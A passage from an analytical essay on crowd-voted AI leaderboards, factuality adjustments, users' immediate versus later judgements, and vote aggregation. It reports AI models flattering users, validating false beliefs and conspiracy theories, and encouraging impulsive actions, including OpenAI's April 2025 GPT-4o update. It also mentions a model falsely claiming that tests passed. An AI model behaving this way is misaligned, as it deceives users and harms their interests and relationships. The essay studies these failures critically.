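Here w is the factuality weight, and Arena sets it at 25 percent. (The full formula includes a small extra penalty that keeps the scores stable.)

Arena says this weight makes it essentially impossible for an unfactual model to top the ranking. Whether that is true depends on how close the votes are. In the simplest case there are only two models, and the predicted result is a weighted average of the vote share and the average fact-checking result. If B wins 60 percent of the votes, A draws level only when the fact-checks favour A by 80 to 20:

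0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.50

| B's share of the votes | B's lead from votes alone | Fact-checking result A needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 points | 53% |
| 60% | 70 points | 80% |
| 64% | 100 points | 92% |
| Over 67% | Over 120 points | Impossible |

The calculation is only a guide, because each model's score on the real leaderboard depends on battles with many others. But it shows that a modest difference in accuracy can change the order at the top, where models are a few points apart. It also shows that a model people like much more than its rivals can be much less accurate and still rank above them.

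Arena also has rules for answers that make no checkable claims. If neither answer makes any, only the vote counts. If just one does and its claims are true on the whole, the fact-check is a tie. If its claims are false on the whole, the other answer wins the fact-check. A model can't reach the top by refusing to answer, because voters dislike refusals and votes still carry three quarters of the weight.

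These rules can leave a serious error unpenalized. Suppose answer A is only a question about which country the tenant lives in, while answer B contains nine true claims about deposits and an invented deadline. B's claims are true on the whole, so the result is a tie despite the invented deadline.

If A had made a few claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the deadline would count against B. With nine claims at 95 percent and the deadline at 5 percent, B averages 86 percent, 9 points below A. But B could halve the gap by adding ten more safe claims, such as the date of a housing act, because the average gives a trivial fact the same weight as a crucial deadline. A developer who trained a model on the combined score might get longer answers padded with true facts.

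### Which models rise and fall

When fact-checking counted for more, OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models scored higher or the same, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models scored lower or the same. Arena found that the scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Most open-source models also scored lower, with exceptions from Mistral and Tencent.

Newer models generally won more votes than older ones but were not always more accurate. OpenAI was the only company whose models improved steadily on both measures. Gemini 2.5 was the most factual Gemini series, although people preferred later ones. Models were most accurate in mathematics and least accurate on legal and government questions, such as the tenant's.

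Google released Gemini 4 after this study, and versions of it held the top three places for text in November, so the July pattern may not apply to the current leaders. Readers also have to switch on the adjusted ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) explains how to do this through a menu of filters, and adds that users can't change the 25 percent weight. Arena's product and leaderboard changelogs list no change to this up to late October 2026, so the adjustment still appears to be opt-in.

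### What fact-checking misses

Arena's agents check only claims that can be settled by searching the web. If a model says that it ran a user's tests and they passed, that may be false and harmful, but no website can show whether it is true. The agents also don't count omissions. An answer can be entirely true and still cost a tenant their deposit because it leaves out that they must file a claim by Friday.

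The checkers are also AI systems, which can make mistakes or rely on poor websites. Arena argues that models are becoming better than people at checking facts, and it tests its agents' probabilities against verified examples. But language models that act as judges tend to favour their own answers, and if checkers accepted claims more readily from models like themselves, the ranking would favour those models. Making the agents search the web for evidence reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Because Arena sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks, a check by outsiders would be useful.

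Arena warns that strict accuracy may not be what people find most useful. It compares a long, helpful answer that is 90 percent true with a very short one that is entirely true, and says people would prefer the short one only when the stakes are extremely high. This is a guess about informed preference, and whether it is right surely depends on which tenth is false. Most people could forgive a wrong founding date in a history of tenancy law, but a wrong deadline would be unacceptable to a tenant asking about a deposit, even though the stakes are not extremely high.

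### Leaving the rest to users

A defender of arenas can welcome fact-checking. People want true answers, so correcting for factual errors serves them by their own standards, and voters still decide about tone, length, emphasis and everything else. In the same way, diners still choose restaurants by taste when inspectors check the kitchens.

This is a good reply where claims can be checked, and it fits the view that votes are evidence of what serves users. But it doesn't fit the stronger view that a good assistant is simply one that users choose, because the defender accepts that an answer can win the vote and still be worse because it contains a false claim.

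A kitchen inspector can close a filthy restaurant however popular it is, but under Arena's combined score, a model that makes more false claims can make up the lost points by being popular with voters. Somebody has to decide how much accuracy counts relative to popularity, and at present Arena does, which raises the question of paternalism.

Facts can't be cleanly separated from everything else either. Voters may pick a confident answer because its confidence makes a false claim believable. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude those votes. Arena keeps them at three quarters of the weight and adds the fact-check, so the model still gets credit for sounding sure of something untrue. Developers face the same difficulty when they combine votes with other rewards in training. In October 2026, for example, Arena trained image models on 5 million votes together with explicit rubrics.

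An arena could give users more control by showing them the fact-check before they vote. The tenant would see that the deadline in answer B was probably false, and could still vote for B if they preferred its letter and planned to look up the date themselves. Their vote would then be much closer to an informed preference. Voting would take longer, and some people would trust the checker even when it was wrong. But the votes would show which errors people are willing to overlook, and Arena could use that to choose a weight.

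## Choices in the moment and judgements made later

People can know all the relevant facts and still pick an answer they soon regret. Late one evening, a woman who has quarrelled with her brother asks an arena for help with a message to him. Answer A is a cutting message that lists everything he has failed to do for their mother. Answer B suggests waiting until morning and offers two calm sentences in case she wants to send something now. Neither answer contains a false claim. She votes for A and sends it.

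The next morning she thinks B was better. This is a later judgement, a person's own assessment of an answer after acting or reflecting on it. She may also wish she took less pleasure in scoring points off her brother. This is an ideal preference, one she would like to have whether or not she has it. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew attention to such wishes with the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants to stop wanting it.

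Ideal preferences and later judgements can differ. The woman might wish she were more forgiving and still think, a week later, that her brother deserved every word, but the arena records only her vote from that evening.

The case for tuning models toward votes assumes that the answer people vote for usually serves them better. If an expert disagrees with a voter, defenders of arenas can accuse the expert of imposing an outside standard, but that objection doesn't apply if the voter later disagrees with her own vote.

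### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) mathematically model someone who keeps using a product for longer than they want to. They had social media feeds in mind, but an item in the model could equally be an assistant's reply.

In the model, two selves share control of one user. The reflective self looks ahead and cares about what the session is worth. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. If it likes that item, the user goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can object, like someone at a party who keeps reaching for another potato chip. Four numbers describe a session:

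- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested;
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time;
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more;
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

At first the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each is worth v − W. After that, the user stays only as long as each new item hooks the impulsive self, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. These have no value to the reflective self and cost W each. So:

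Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all, and both figures are zero.

Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the reflective self wants five items on average. The developer now makes the items more tempting:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Benefit if tempting items are no more valuable | Benefit if they are also more valuable (v = 2 + p) |
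|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 |

If tempting items are no more valuable, use doubles while the benefit falls from five to zero. Any further increase in p makes the user stay away, so a developer who watches only usage sees it grow steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, use is always highest when the user gets no benefit.

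In the last column, whatever makes items tempting also makes them better, as when an assistant's jokes make an explanation easier to follow. Use and benefit rise together until p is about 0.55. After that, use keeps growing but the benefit falls.

A developer could also double use in a way that users would welcome. If p stays at zero and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the reflective self wants ten items instead of five, and the benefit also doubles, to ten. A developer who sees only session length can't tell this case from the one in which the benefit disappears. The developer in the model wants only to make users better off, but mistakenly treats use as a sign of benefit.

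The model shows that use and benefit can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume an answer to a philosophical question when they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. An arena voter chooses between two answers, which gives the calm answer a better chance than it would have in a feed that shows one tempting item after another. But the impulsive self can vote too, as the woman did when she was angry, and the record doesn't show which self cast the vote.

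### What users of Claude approved of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at real users' conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might "disempower" its users, by which they meant three things:

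- giving users a distorted picture of reality, for example by confirming that relatives are spying on them;
- making moral judgements for them, as when users ask whether they are good people and accept the verdict;
- taking over actions that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing every message in a romance.

To protect privacy, language models read the conversations. A small model removed the irrelevant ones, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard when there are only four levels.

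Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 such cases. Counting moderate cases too, the researchers flagged about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software.

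To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, which users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't simply that people rate more generously when they talk about relationships.

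However, a conversation that carries a risk of harm may not have caused any yet. Someone who asks for a complete message to a former partner and gets a good one has every reason to be pleased. The researchers therefore also looked at conversations with signs that harm had occurred. Approval was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but substantially below average when they had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that conflicted with those values.

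The ratings are low partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often relied on expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from someone who had sent a message that Claude wrote, and a person who comes back to complain is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Still, approval fell where users had recognised that something was wrong and stayed high where most of them had not, so it seems to track what users have noticed better than what has happened to them.

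Most people who regret a message probably never return to tell the assistant. Sharma and colleagues found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent of conversations in the December sample and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent, and they consider these figures lower bounds. They also could not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, which a lonely person might have liked even better.

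The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which is used in training to predict the answers people will like, favours disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, collected 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to pick the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. If the model favoured disempowering answers, it would have picked them more often as the samples grew. Their share hardly changed. Anthropic had trained this model for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may have offset some of the effect of users' approval, but selecting answers with it didn't make disempowering ones less common.

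### Advice that takes the user's side

To find out whether an assistant's agreement causes people to like it, researchers have to assign at random who gets agreement, because ratings of past conversations can't show this. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

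They first measured how common it is. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 language models 2,000 posts in which the forum had decided against the poster. On average, the models approved of the poster's actions in 51 percent of cases.

Then they ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum. The first also varied how human the reply sounded, and the second told some participants that a person had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that either supported them or didn't. Afterwards they rated how far they were in the right and how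 willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Compared with people who got the critical reply, those who got the supportive one changed as follows:

| Experiment | Belief in being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying stated source | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

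The effects in the live chat were smaller, about one point for being in the right and half a point for willingness to repair, on seven-point scales. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

Participants also rated the quality of the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher, trusted their source more and were more willing to come back with similar questions. They trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI system than when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

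Participants may have rated the sycophantic model highly partly because they didn't realise it was siding with them. They often called it "objective" or "fair". Someone who wants an outside opinion and doesn't notice that they are getting their own back has made much the same mistake as a voter who believes an invented deadline.

No group in the experiments received a neutral reply, a gap the researchers acknowledge. The critical model disapproved of what participants had done, so the groups may differ partly because criticism made people more apologetic. This matters most in the live chat. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the paper, that they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Nobody established who had been at fault, so some of the people who became more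 willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

The researchers also took all their measurements straight after the conversation. They found that people give higher ratings to an assistant that takes their side, and that such an assistant makes people less willing to mend a quarrel. Measurements taken that early can't show that anyone later thought less of the advice. The person harmed may be the friend who never gets an apology, while the user remains satisfied. Such harm to other people would be a good reason to worry about sycophancy, but it wouldn't be a conflict between the user's choice and the user's later judgement.

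### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between users' immediate approval and other evidence when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, which about 500 million people then used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began to restore the previous version on Monday.

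OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The company trains its models with a mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

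Before OpenAI released the update, the company's standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite these doubts because of the users' approval, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

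This is stronger evidence than a critic's opinion, because the company that relied on the signal now says the signal misled it. But it isn't a controlled experiment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how much the thumbs data contributed. It also doesn't publish figures on how much users liked the new version, during the test or afterwards.

Defenders of user choice can also find support in this story. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched during the weekend in which it changed its mind. People may have enjoyed the flattery in a brief trial and found it tiresome after two days. If so, the lesson would be to listen to users for longer, not to let testers decide. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, took this view. It blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction a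 heavy weight. Users never all agreed, however, and many protested when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o itself.

### Asking people what they want to want, or what they think afterwards

A developer who wants to do this has to measure something other than clicks, such as what people say in advance they would like to prefer. In 2023 Poruz Khambatta and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 6,000 people, comparing personalised recommendations aimed at each person's actual preferences with ones aimed at their ideal preferences. The system aimed at ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but its users felt better off and were more likely to think they had spent their time well. They were also willing to pay more for it and more likely to say they would use it again.

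That result counts against the idea that businesses can't afford to look beyond clicks. But the result relies on self-reports from a short experiment, and people who have just followed their ideals may briefly feel virtuous without being any happier a month later.

Another method is to collect feedback after the consequences are known. When people rate advice immediately, they have to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence the guess. Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has a feature they need, and the assistant confidently says yes. The shopper is pleased until the television arrives without it. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed approximating later feedback by simulating what would happen after the advice and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating. In simulations and in tests with people, models trained on this feedback served users' goals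 better than models trained on immediate ratings.

The method suits questions like the shopper's because the outcome is clear and easy to simulate. A language model can probably predict what happens when someone buys the wrong television. It is much harder to predict how the brother will respond to two calm sentences, and a rater who sees a simulated reconciliation may come to believe something false.

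Developers can wait for the actual outcome instead. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer a mode trained and tested on delayed results, such as less regret and steady progress toward the user's goals. They say the main technical obstacle is assigning credit. If the woman and her brother are on good terms again by spring, the cause might be any of forty replies from the assistant, or a talk with their aunt.

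Even measuring the effect of a whole model takes many people. Suppose 50 percent of users are still happy with one version's advice a month later, compared with 55 percent for another version. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a developer would need later judgements from about 1,600 people per version. If one user in ten answers the follow-up message, the developer must contact 16,000 per version. That is easy for a company with hundreds of millions of users but much harder for an arena that ranks hundreds of models. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. For example, the advice may have gone badly for more of them.

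People vote on Arena before acting on an answer, so their votes don't show how they would judge it later. An arena could write to some of its voters a week later, show them both answers again and ask which they would choose now. If most people stuck to their first choice, the case for arenas would be considerably stronger. If they changed their minds mainly about certain kinds of answer, such as flattering ones, the results would show which votes to distrust.

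### Whether the later self knows better

Follow-up questions are worth asking only if the later answer deserves some weight, and there are good reasons to think it often does. In the morning, the woman knows how her brother reacted, which she didn't know when she voted. She is also no longer angry, and she is the one who has to live with the result.

But people also judge past decisions unfairly. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions to volunteers and varied only the outcomes. The volunteers thought worse of the same decision to operate when the patient had died, although the surgeon had known the same facts in both cases. Users are likely to judge assistants the same way. A tenant who follows sound advice but loses the deposit because the landlord goes bankrupt may regret taking the advice. A developer who trained on that regret would penalise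 a good answer.

Memory causes errors too. In a 1993 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, people held one hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for thirty more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When they had to repeat one of the two, most chose the longer trial, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. They misjudged which trial had been worse, apparently because the longer one had ended better. Similarly, a friendly closing paragraph might improve people's memory of a conversation that had wasted their time.

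The absence of regret is no more reliable. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories and other falsehoods that Claude had confirmed. Some lost money, damaged their relationships or became isolated. Most still held the belief and expressed no regret. If a developer had surveyed them a month later, many would probably have said that the assistant had shown them the truth.

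These users' later judgement can't be an independent check on the advice, because the advice helped form it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discussed a gentler version of the problem in 2009. A teenager who has a child may later love the child so much that she can't wish she had waited. Her gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show that having a baby at that age was a good decision. Similarly, a model trained only on later approval could be rewarded for giving good advice or for changing people until they approved of bad advice.

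Ideal preferences have a similar weakness. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a wish about one's desires is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. Sometimes it clearly shouldn't. A gay man who grew up in a hostile community may wish he were not attracted to men, but an assistant that helped him suppress the attraction would not be serving his true self. Many people also have ideals they adopted from others and never examined, such as the wish to enjoy opera.

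A wish to hand over decisions isn't always impulsive. Sharma and colleagues allow that the high approval they found could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also say that deference is harmful only if it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions that don't fit their values. A man who hates writing difficult emails may decide, calmly and after years of trying, to let an assistant write them all. When he approves of a complete draft and dislikes an answer that asks him to explore his feelings, he is following his considered view. The study's ratings would flag many of his conversations, even though he might never have reason to regret them.

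So a judgement isn't more authoritative just because it comes later. The woman's verdict in the morning is better evidence than her vote because she has learned something relevant, her anger has passed and nobody has tried to sway her in the meantime. If her brother had misread a kind message and she blamed the assistant for it, her first judgement might have been the sounder one. Her later judgement may also depend on when she makes it. She might regret the cutting message for a month but be glad of it after a year, once it had led to her first honest conversation with her brother.

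When users' choices conflict with their later judgements, a developer can't simply switch to the later judgements. But the conflict is a reason to find out which are better informed, and a developer who looked only at votes would not have noticed it.

People can also settle some of these conflicts for themselves in advance. Anderson and colleagues propose a mode in which users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks problems through with them or challenges them, and can overrule it at any time. If the woman had asked on a quiet afternoon for an assistant that challenges her when she is angry, its suggestion at eleven that night to wait until morning would have been at her own request, and she could still have overruled it.

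## From one person's choice to the verdict of a crowd

A woman who asks for an assistant that challenges her is deciding about her own conversations. When she votes in an arena, her vote also counts toward a score that developers use to shape the assistant her brother will talk to, and her authority over her own interests doesn't extend to his.

Suppose 60 percent of users prefer long, warm answers and 40 percent prefer short, plain ones. They all know what suits them, vote carefully and never regret their votes. Under consumer sovereignty, each person would get the kind they chose. On an arena, the long-answer model beats the short-answer one by 60 votes to 40, a lead of about 70 rating points. If a developer tunes its only model toward that score, 40 percent of users get the kind they voted against, even though everyone voted for what suited them.

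The economist James Buchanan saw the same difference between markets and elections. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023), he thought that voting works fully like market exchange only when everyone has to agree. Under any other rule, some people can impose costs on others without their consent. Sometimes that is hard to avoid, as when a town has to decide whether to build a project to protect houses on a floodplain. In this example from Econlib's *Public Choice*, homeowners on higher ground must help pay for the project if they lose the vote. An assistant's tone doesn't require a collective decision like this, because two neighbours can easily use assistants with different tones.

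Pooling also hides how much each person has at stake. Suppose the 60 percent pick the long answer 88 times in 100, and the 40 percent pick the short one 98 times in 100. In the Bradley–Terry formula, those rates correspond to a benefit of 2 units for the first group and 4 for the second. The long answer wins the vote but is worse on average:

Share of votes: 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.54

Average benefit: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4

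The long answer would also get 54 percent if all users were nearly indifferent and leaned slightly toward it, in which case it would be better on average. With one vote from each person, no analysis can tell these two populations apart. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) starts from an earlier proof of this problem and shows that a modest number of repeated votes by the same person on the same task would solve it. Chatbot Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per user. The solution also assumes that the more consistently people choose an answer, the more they benefit from it, and that it makes sense to add one person's benefit to another's.

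### How much users disagree

This matters little if most users want the same thing. Arena's public data record the language of each prompt, but not voters' ages or nationalities. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 37,109 votes on 23 models from 2025 by language into English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Some pairs of models ranked differently depending on the language. For example, English-language voters preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voters in the other three languages preferred Gemini.

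The five pairs with the most disagreement have reported reversal rates of 42 to 47 percent. These figures match the chance that two randomly drawn votes on a pair come from language groups with opposite majorities. Calculated this way, the rate can't exceed 50 percent, and a narrow majority counts as much as a large one.

The samples are also tiny. The comparison of Opus and Gemini rests on 54 votes in English, 17 in Polish, 10 in Russian and 5 in Chinese. Even if both models in a pair were equally popular in every language, English voters would favor one model while voters in the other three languages all favored the other about one time in eight by chance. This split appears in four of the five pairs, but with 253 pairs to choose from, four such cases prove little.

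A second result from the same researchers is more convincing. Their method picked Gemini 2.5 Pro alone when they pooled the votes, but a mixture of four models when they looked for the mixture that best served the worst-served language group. On votes the researchers had set aside, such mixtures also did better for the worst-served group and modestly worse for the best-served group. Part of the gain may come from mixtures being less sensitive to chance, but differences between languages probably explain some of it.

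When researchers know who the voters are, age seems to divide their preferences most. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. But people may disagree less when they answer a narrower question. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports 9,702 judgements of how persuasive models were. Rankings by age group closely matched the overall ranking, with agreement of 0.98 for people aged 18 to 30 and 0.93 for those aged 61 to 70, where 1 is perfect. The overall ranking includes each group's own judgements, which raises these figures somewhat.

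*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated a separate ranking of models for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, out of 13,383 users in the data. It then measured how closely each personal ranking matched the pooled one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores, which would make the public ranking useless to a typical user, but 0.43 with Elo, the chess rating method that updates scores after each game.

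The same votes produced both figures, so the lower one can't simply measure differences in taste. These users wrote 59 different prompts on average. If each prompt led to one vote, and a user's votes covered 20 models, each model appeared in about six votes. A model with a true win rate of 60 percent would win three or fewer of its six votes about 46 percent of the time. Personal rankings would differ a lot from the pooled one even if everyone had the same taste. To measure real disagreement, researchers would have to simulate users with identical tastes and see how much lower the actual correlations are than the simulated ones.

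Gârbacea and colleagues do find signs of real differences between users. They predicted personal Elo rankings from the topics people asked about and their writing style, with 35 percent less error than by assuming that everyone matched the average. For Bradley–Terry rankings, the reduction was 12 percent. But they tested the predictor on only 18 users and used the same 18 to choose its design, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

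### Similar models and Luce's axiom

Giving each model a single score also assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available, a condition the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The usual counterexample is a town where half the commuters take a red bus and half drive. The bus company then adds a blue bus on the same route. If the odds between the red bus and the car stayed even, each option would get a third of the commuters. More plausibly, the drivers keep driving and the two buses share the other half, so the red bus now has one passenger for every two drivers.

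Arena shows two answers at a time, so its votes can test only a related rule that any single score implies: A's odds against C must equal A's odds against B multiplied by B's odds against C. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, checked this rule on 1.8 million votes and found that it fails for closely related models. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of the votes that picked a winner, but their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. On Arena's scale, those percentages correspond to leads of about 105 and 73 points.

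The distortion was larger when the two models were more closely related. Votes between dated versions of the same model were as one-sided as the formula would predict for a score gap 37 percent larger. The figure was 26 percent for models of different sizes from the same generation, and 12 percent for other models from the same company.

One explanation is that people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Disagreement among voters could have the same effect. Two versions of one model may both be long and warm, so voters have no difference in style to disagree about, and most may agree on which version is better. If the same model faces a terse rival, voters also split over style, which pulls the result toward even. Bakshi and colleagues can't use Arena's votes to tell these explanations apart.

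A score summarises a model's record against a mixture of opponents, and it can't predict every pairing accurately. This error has little effect on the order of the leaderboard, because about 89 percent of the votes were between unrelated models. Correcting for family relationships moved no model by more than three places. The error matters more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes would give the new version's win rate to within roughly 3 percentage points.

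They tested the axiom itself with AI judges that chose between two or three answers. Across prompts, adding a near-copy of an answer took votes mostly from the answer it copied, as with the buses. Within single prompts the effect was smaller and might have been due to chance. It is uncertain how far human voters would behave the same way.

### Who turns up to vote

A pooled score can fail to reflect what even the majority of users prefer, because voters are not a random sample of users. Suppose people who like short answers are 60 percent of an assistant's users but visit the arena half as often as the rest. They then cast 30 votes for every 40 from the others, or 43 percent of the total, and the ranking favours long answers even though most users prefer short ones.

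Voters' prompts suggest that Arena's visitors are unusual. About 30 percent of the 135,634 prompts studied in *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) concerned software and AI. More than 1,000 were only greetings, and users still picked a winner in 79 percent of those cases. Visitors asked 205 times how many r's there are in "strawberry", a popular question for exposing models' mistakes.

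The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, and is unusually open about these limits. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, mostly in French. It requires no account so that people who know little about AI can vote easily, but that choice causes several of its limits. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, say that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that outreach through schools and other institutions reinforces this. The site records no ages, jobs or education levels, so its operators can't measure the imbalance or give more weight to groups who rarely vote.

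The prompts are unrepresentative too. Since the site may publish anything people type, many avoid asking about work or confidential matters. A tenant in a dispute, for example, might well take the landlord's letter elsewhere. Visitors also tend to write short, simple prompts to test the models. Termignon and colleagues call their ranking "indicative rather than definitive", a description that roughly fits any ranking based on volunteers.

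### Picking another model

Defenders can reply that nobody has to use the winner. People who like short answers can switch to another assistant, and Econlib makes a similar exception for people who can easily move to another town when they lose a vote. This reply is strong as long as people use the ranking only as a guide, because a reader who sees which model is first can still try the tenth and keep it.

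It is weaker when developers use the ranking as a target, because the ranking then affects which models exist. Suppose one company already offers long answers. A second company could expect 30 percent of all users if it also offered long answers (half of the 60 percent who prefer them), but 40 percent if it offered short ones, so competition for customers gives it a reason to serve the minority. But on the arena, a short-answer model gets only 40 percent of the votes against each long-answer rival, no matter how many there are, so competition for rank pushes both companies toward long answers.

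Markets can neglect minorities too. *Who Benefits Whom in Daily Newspaper Markets?*, a study of black and white newspaper readers in the United States, explains that when a product has high fixed costs, companies supply only versions that a substantial group wants. Yet *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* notes that a smaller range for minorities doesn't by itself prove that the market is biased against them. A thousand people can't reasonably expect a company to train a leading model for them alone. But changing the length or tone of an existing model's answers costs far less, so high fixed costs don't justify ignoring the style preferences of 40 percent of users.

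### Smaller crowds and individual choices

Separate rankings by category and language help when people's needs differ along those lines. Jung and colleagues found that rankings for different kinds of prompt correlated with the overall ranking at values from 0.60 to above 0.93. None of the eight Claude models in their data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. That ranking would be much more useful than the general one to someone who works with spreadsheets.

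But ranking by category only divides the crowd into smaller crowds. If 60 percent of people with legal questions want long answers, a developer who tunes its legal advice toward their votes still overrides the other 40 percent. A developer who follows a Polish-language ranking likewise overrides Polish speakers who disagree with most of the others. Each category also has fewer votes than the whole, so chance affects its ranking more.

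A list can at least include models that minorities prefer. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the top places so that no large group of users would prefer a model outside the list to every model on it. If all the models in a top ten gave long answers and 40 percent of users wanted short ones, a short-answer model would have to replace one of the ten. The method needs roughly as many comparisons from each user as there are places on the list, which is more than most visitors provide. It helps people who pick from the list, but not users of a company that builds only the model in first place.

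User-weighted rankings give each reader more control. Jung and colleagues built a tool in which people select the kinds of prompt they care about, set a weight for each and watch the ranking change. They tried it with ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models. The reader decides how much mathematics or history counts, but other people's votes still determine which model is better at each. Someone who gives all the weight to legal questions therefore gets a ranking based on the preferences of people who voted on legal questions, rather than their own. And if someone uses the tool to choose a model for a tutoring app, the students who use the app haven't chosen the weights or the model.

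A ranking based only on one person's votes would restore individual choice, but few people vote often enough to produce a reliable one. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest matching new users with people who ask about similar topics in a similar style. This may work well as a recommendation, though it still relies on a crowd, only a smaller one. Two people who write alike can also want different answers, so the user needs to be able to reject the match.

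For tone and length, people can tell the assistant what they want. A setting for short answers gives the 40 percent what they chose without taking anything from the 60 percent, and it requires no votes. Some people will never open the settings, so a developer still has to pick a default. The pooled vote is useful for picking one, provided the voters resemble the users. If long answers are the default, 60 percent of users have nothing to change, and the rest can switch.

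## When a developer's decision counts as paternalism

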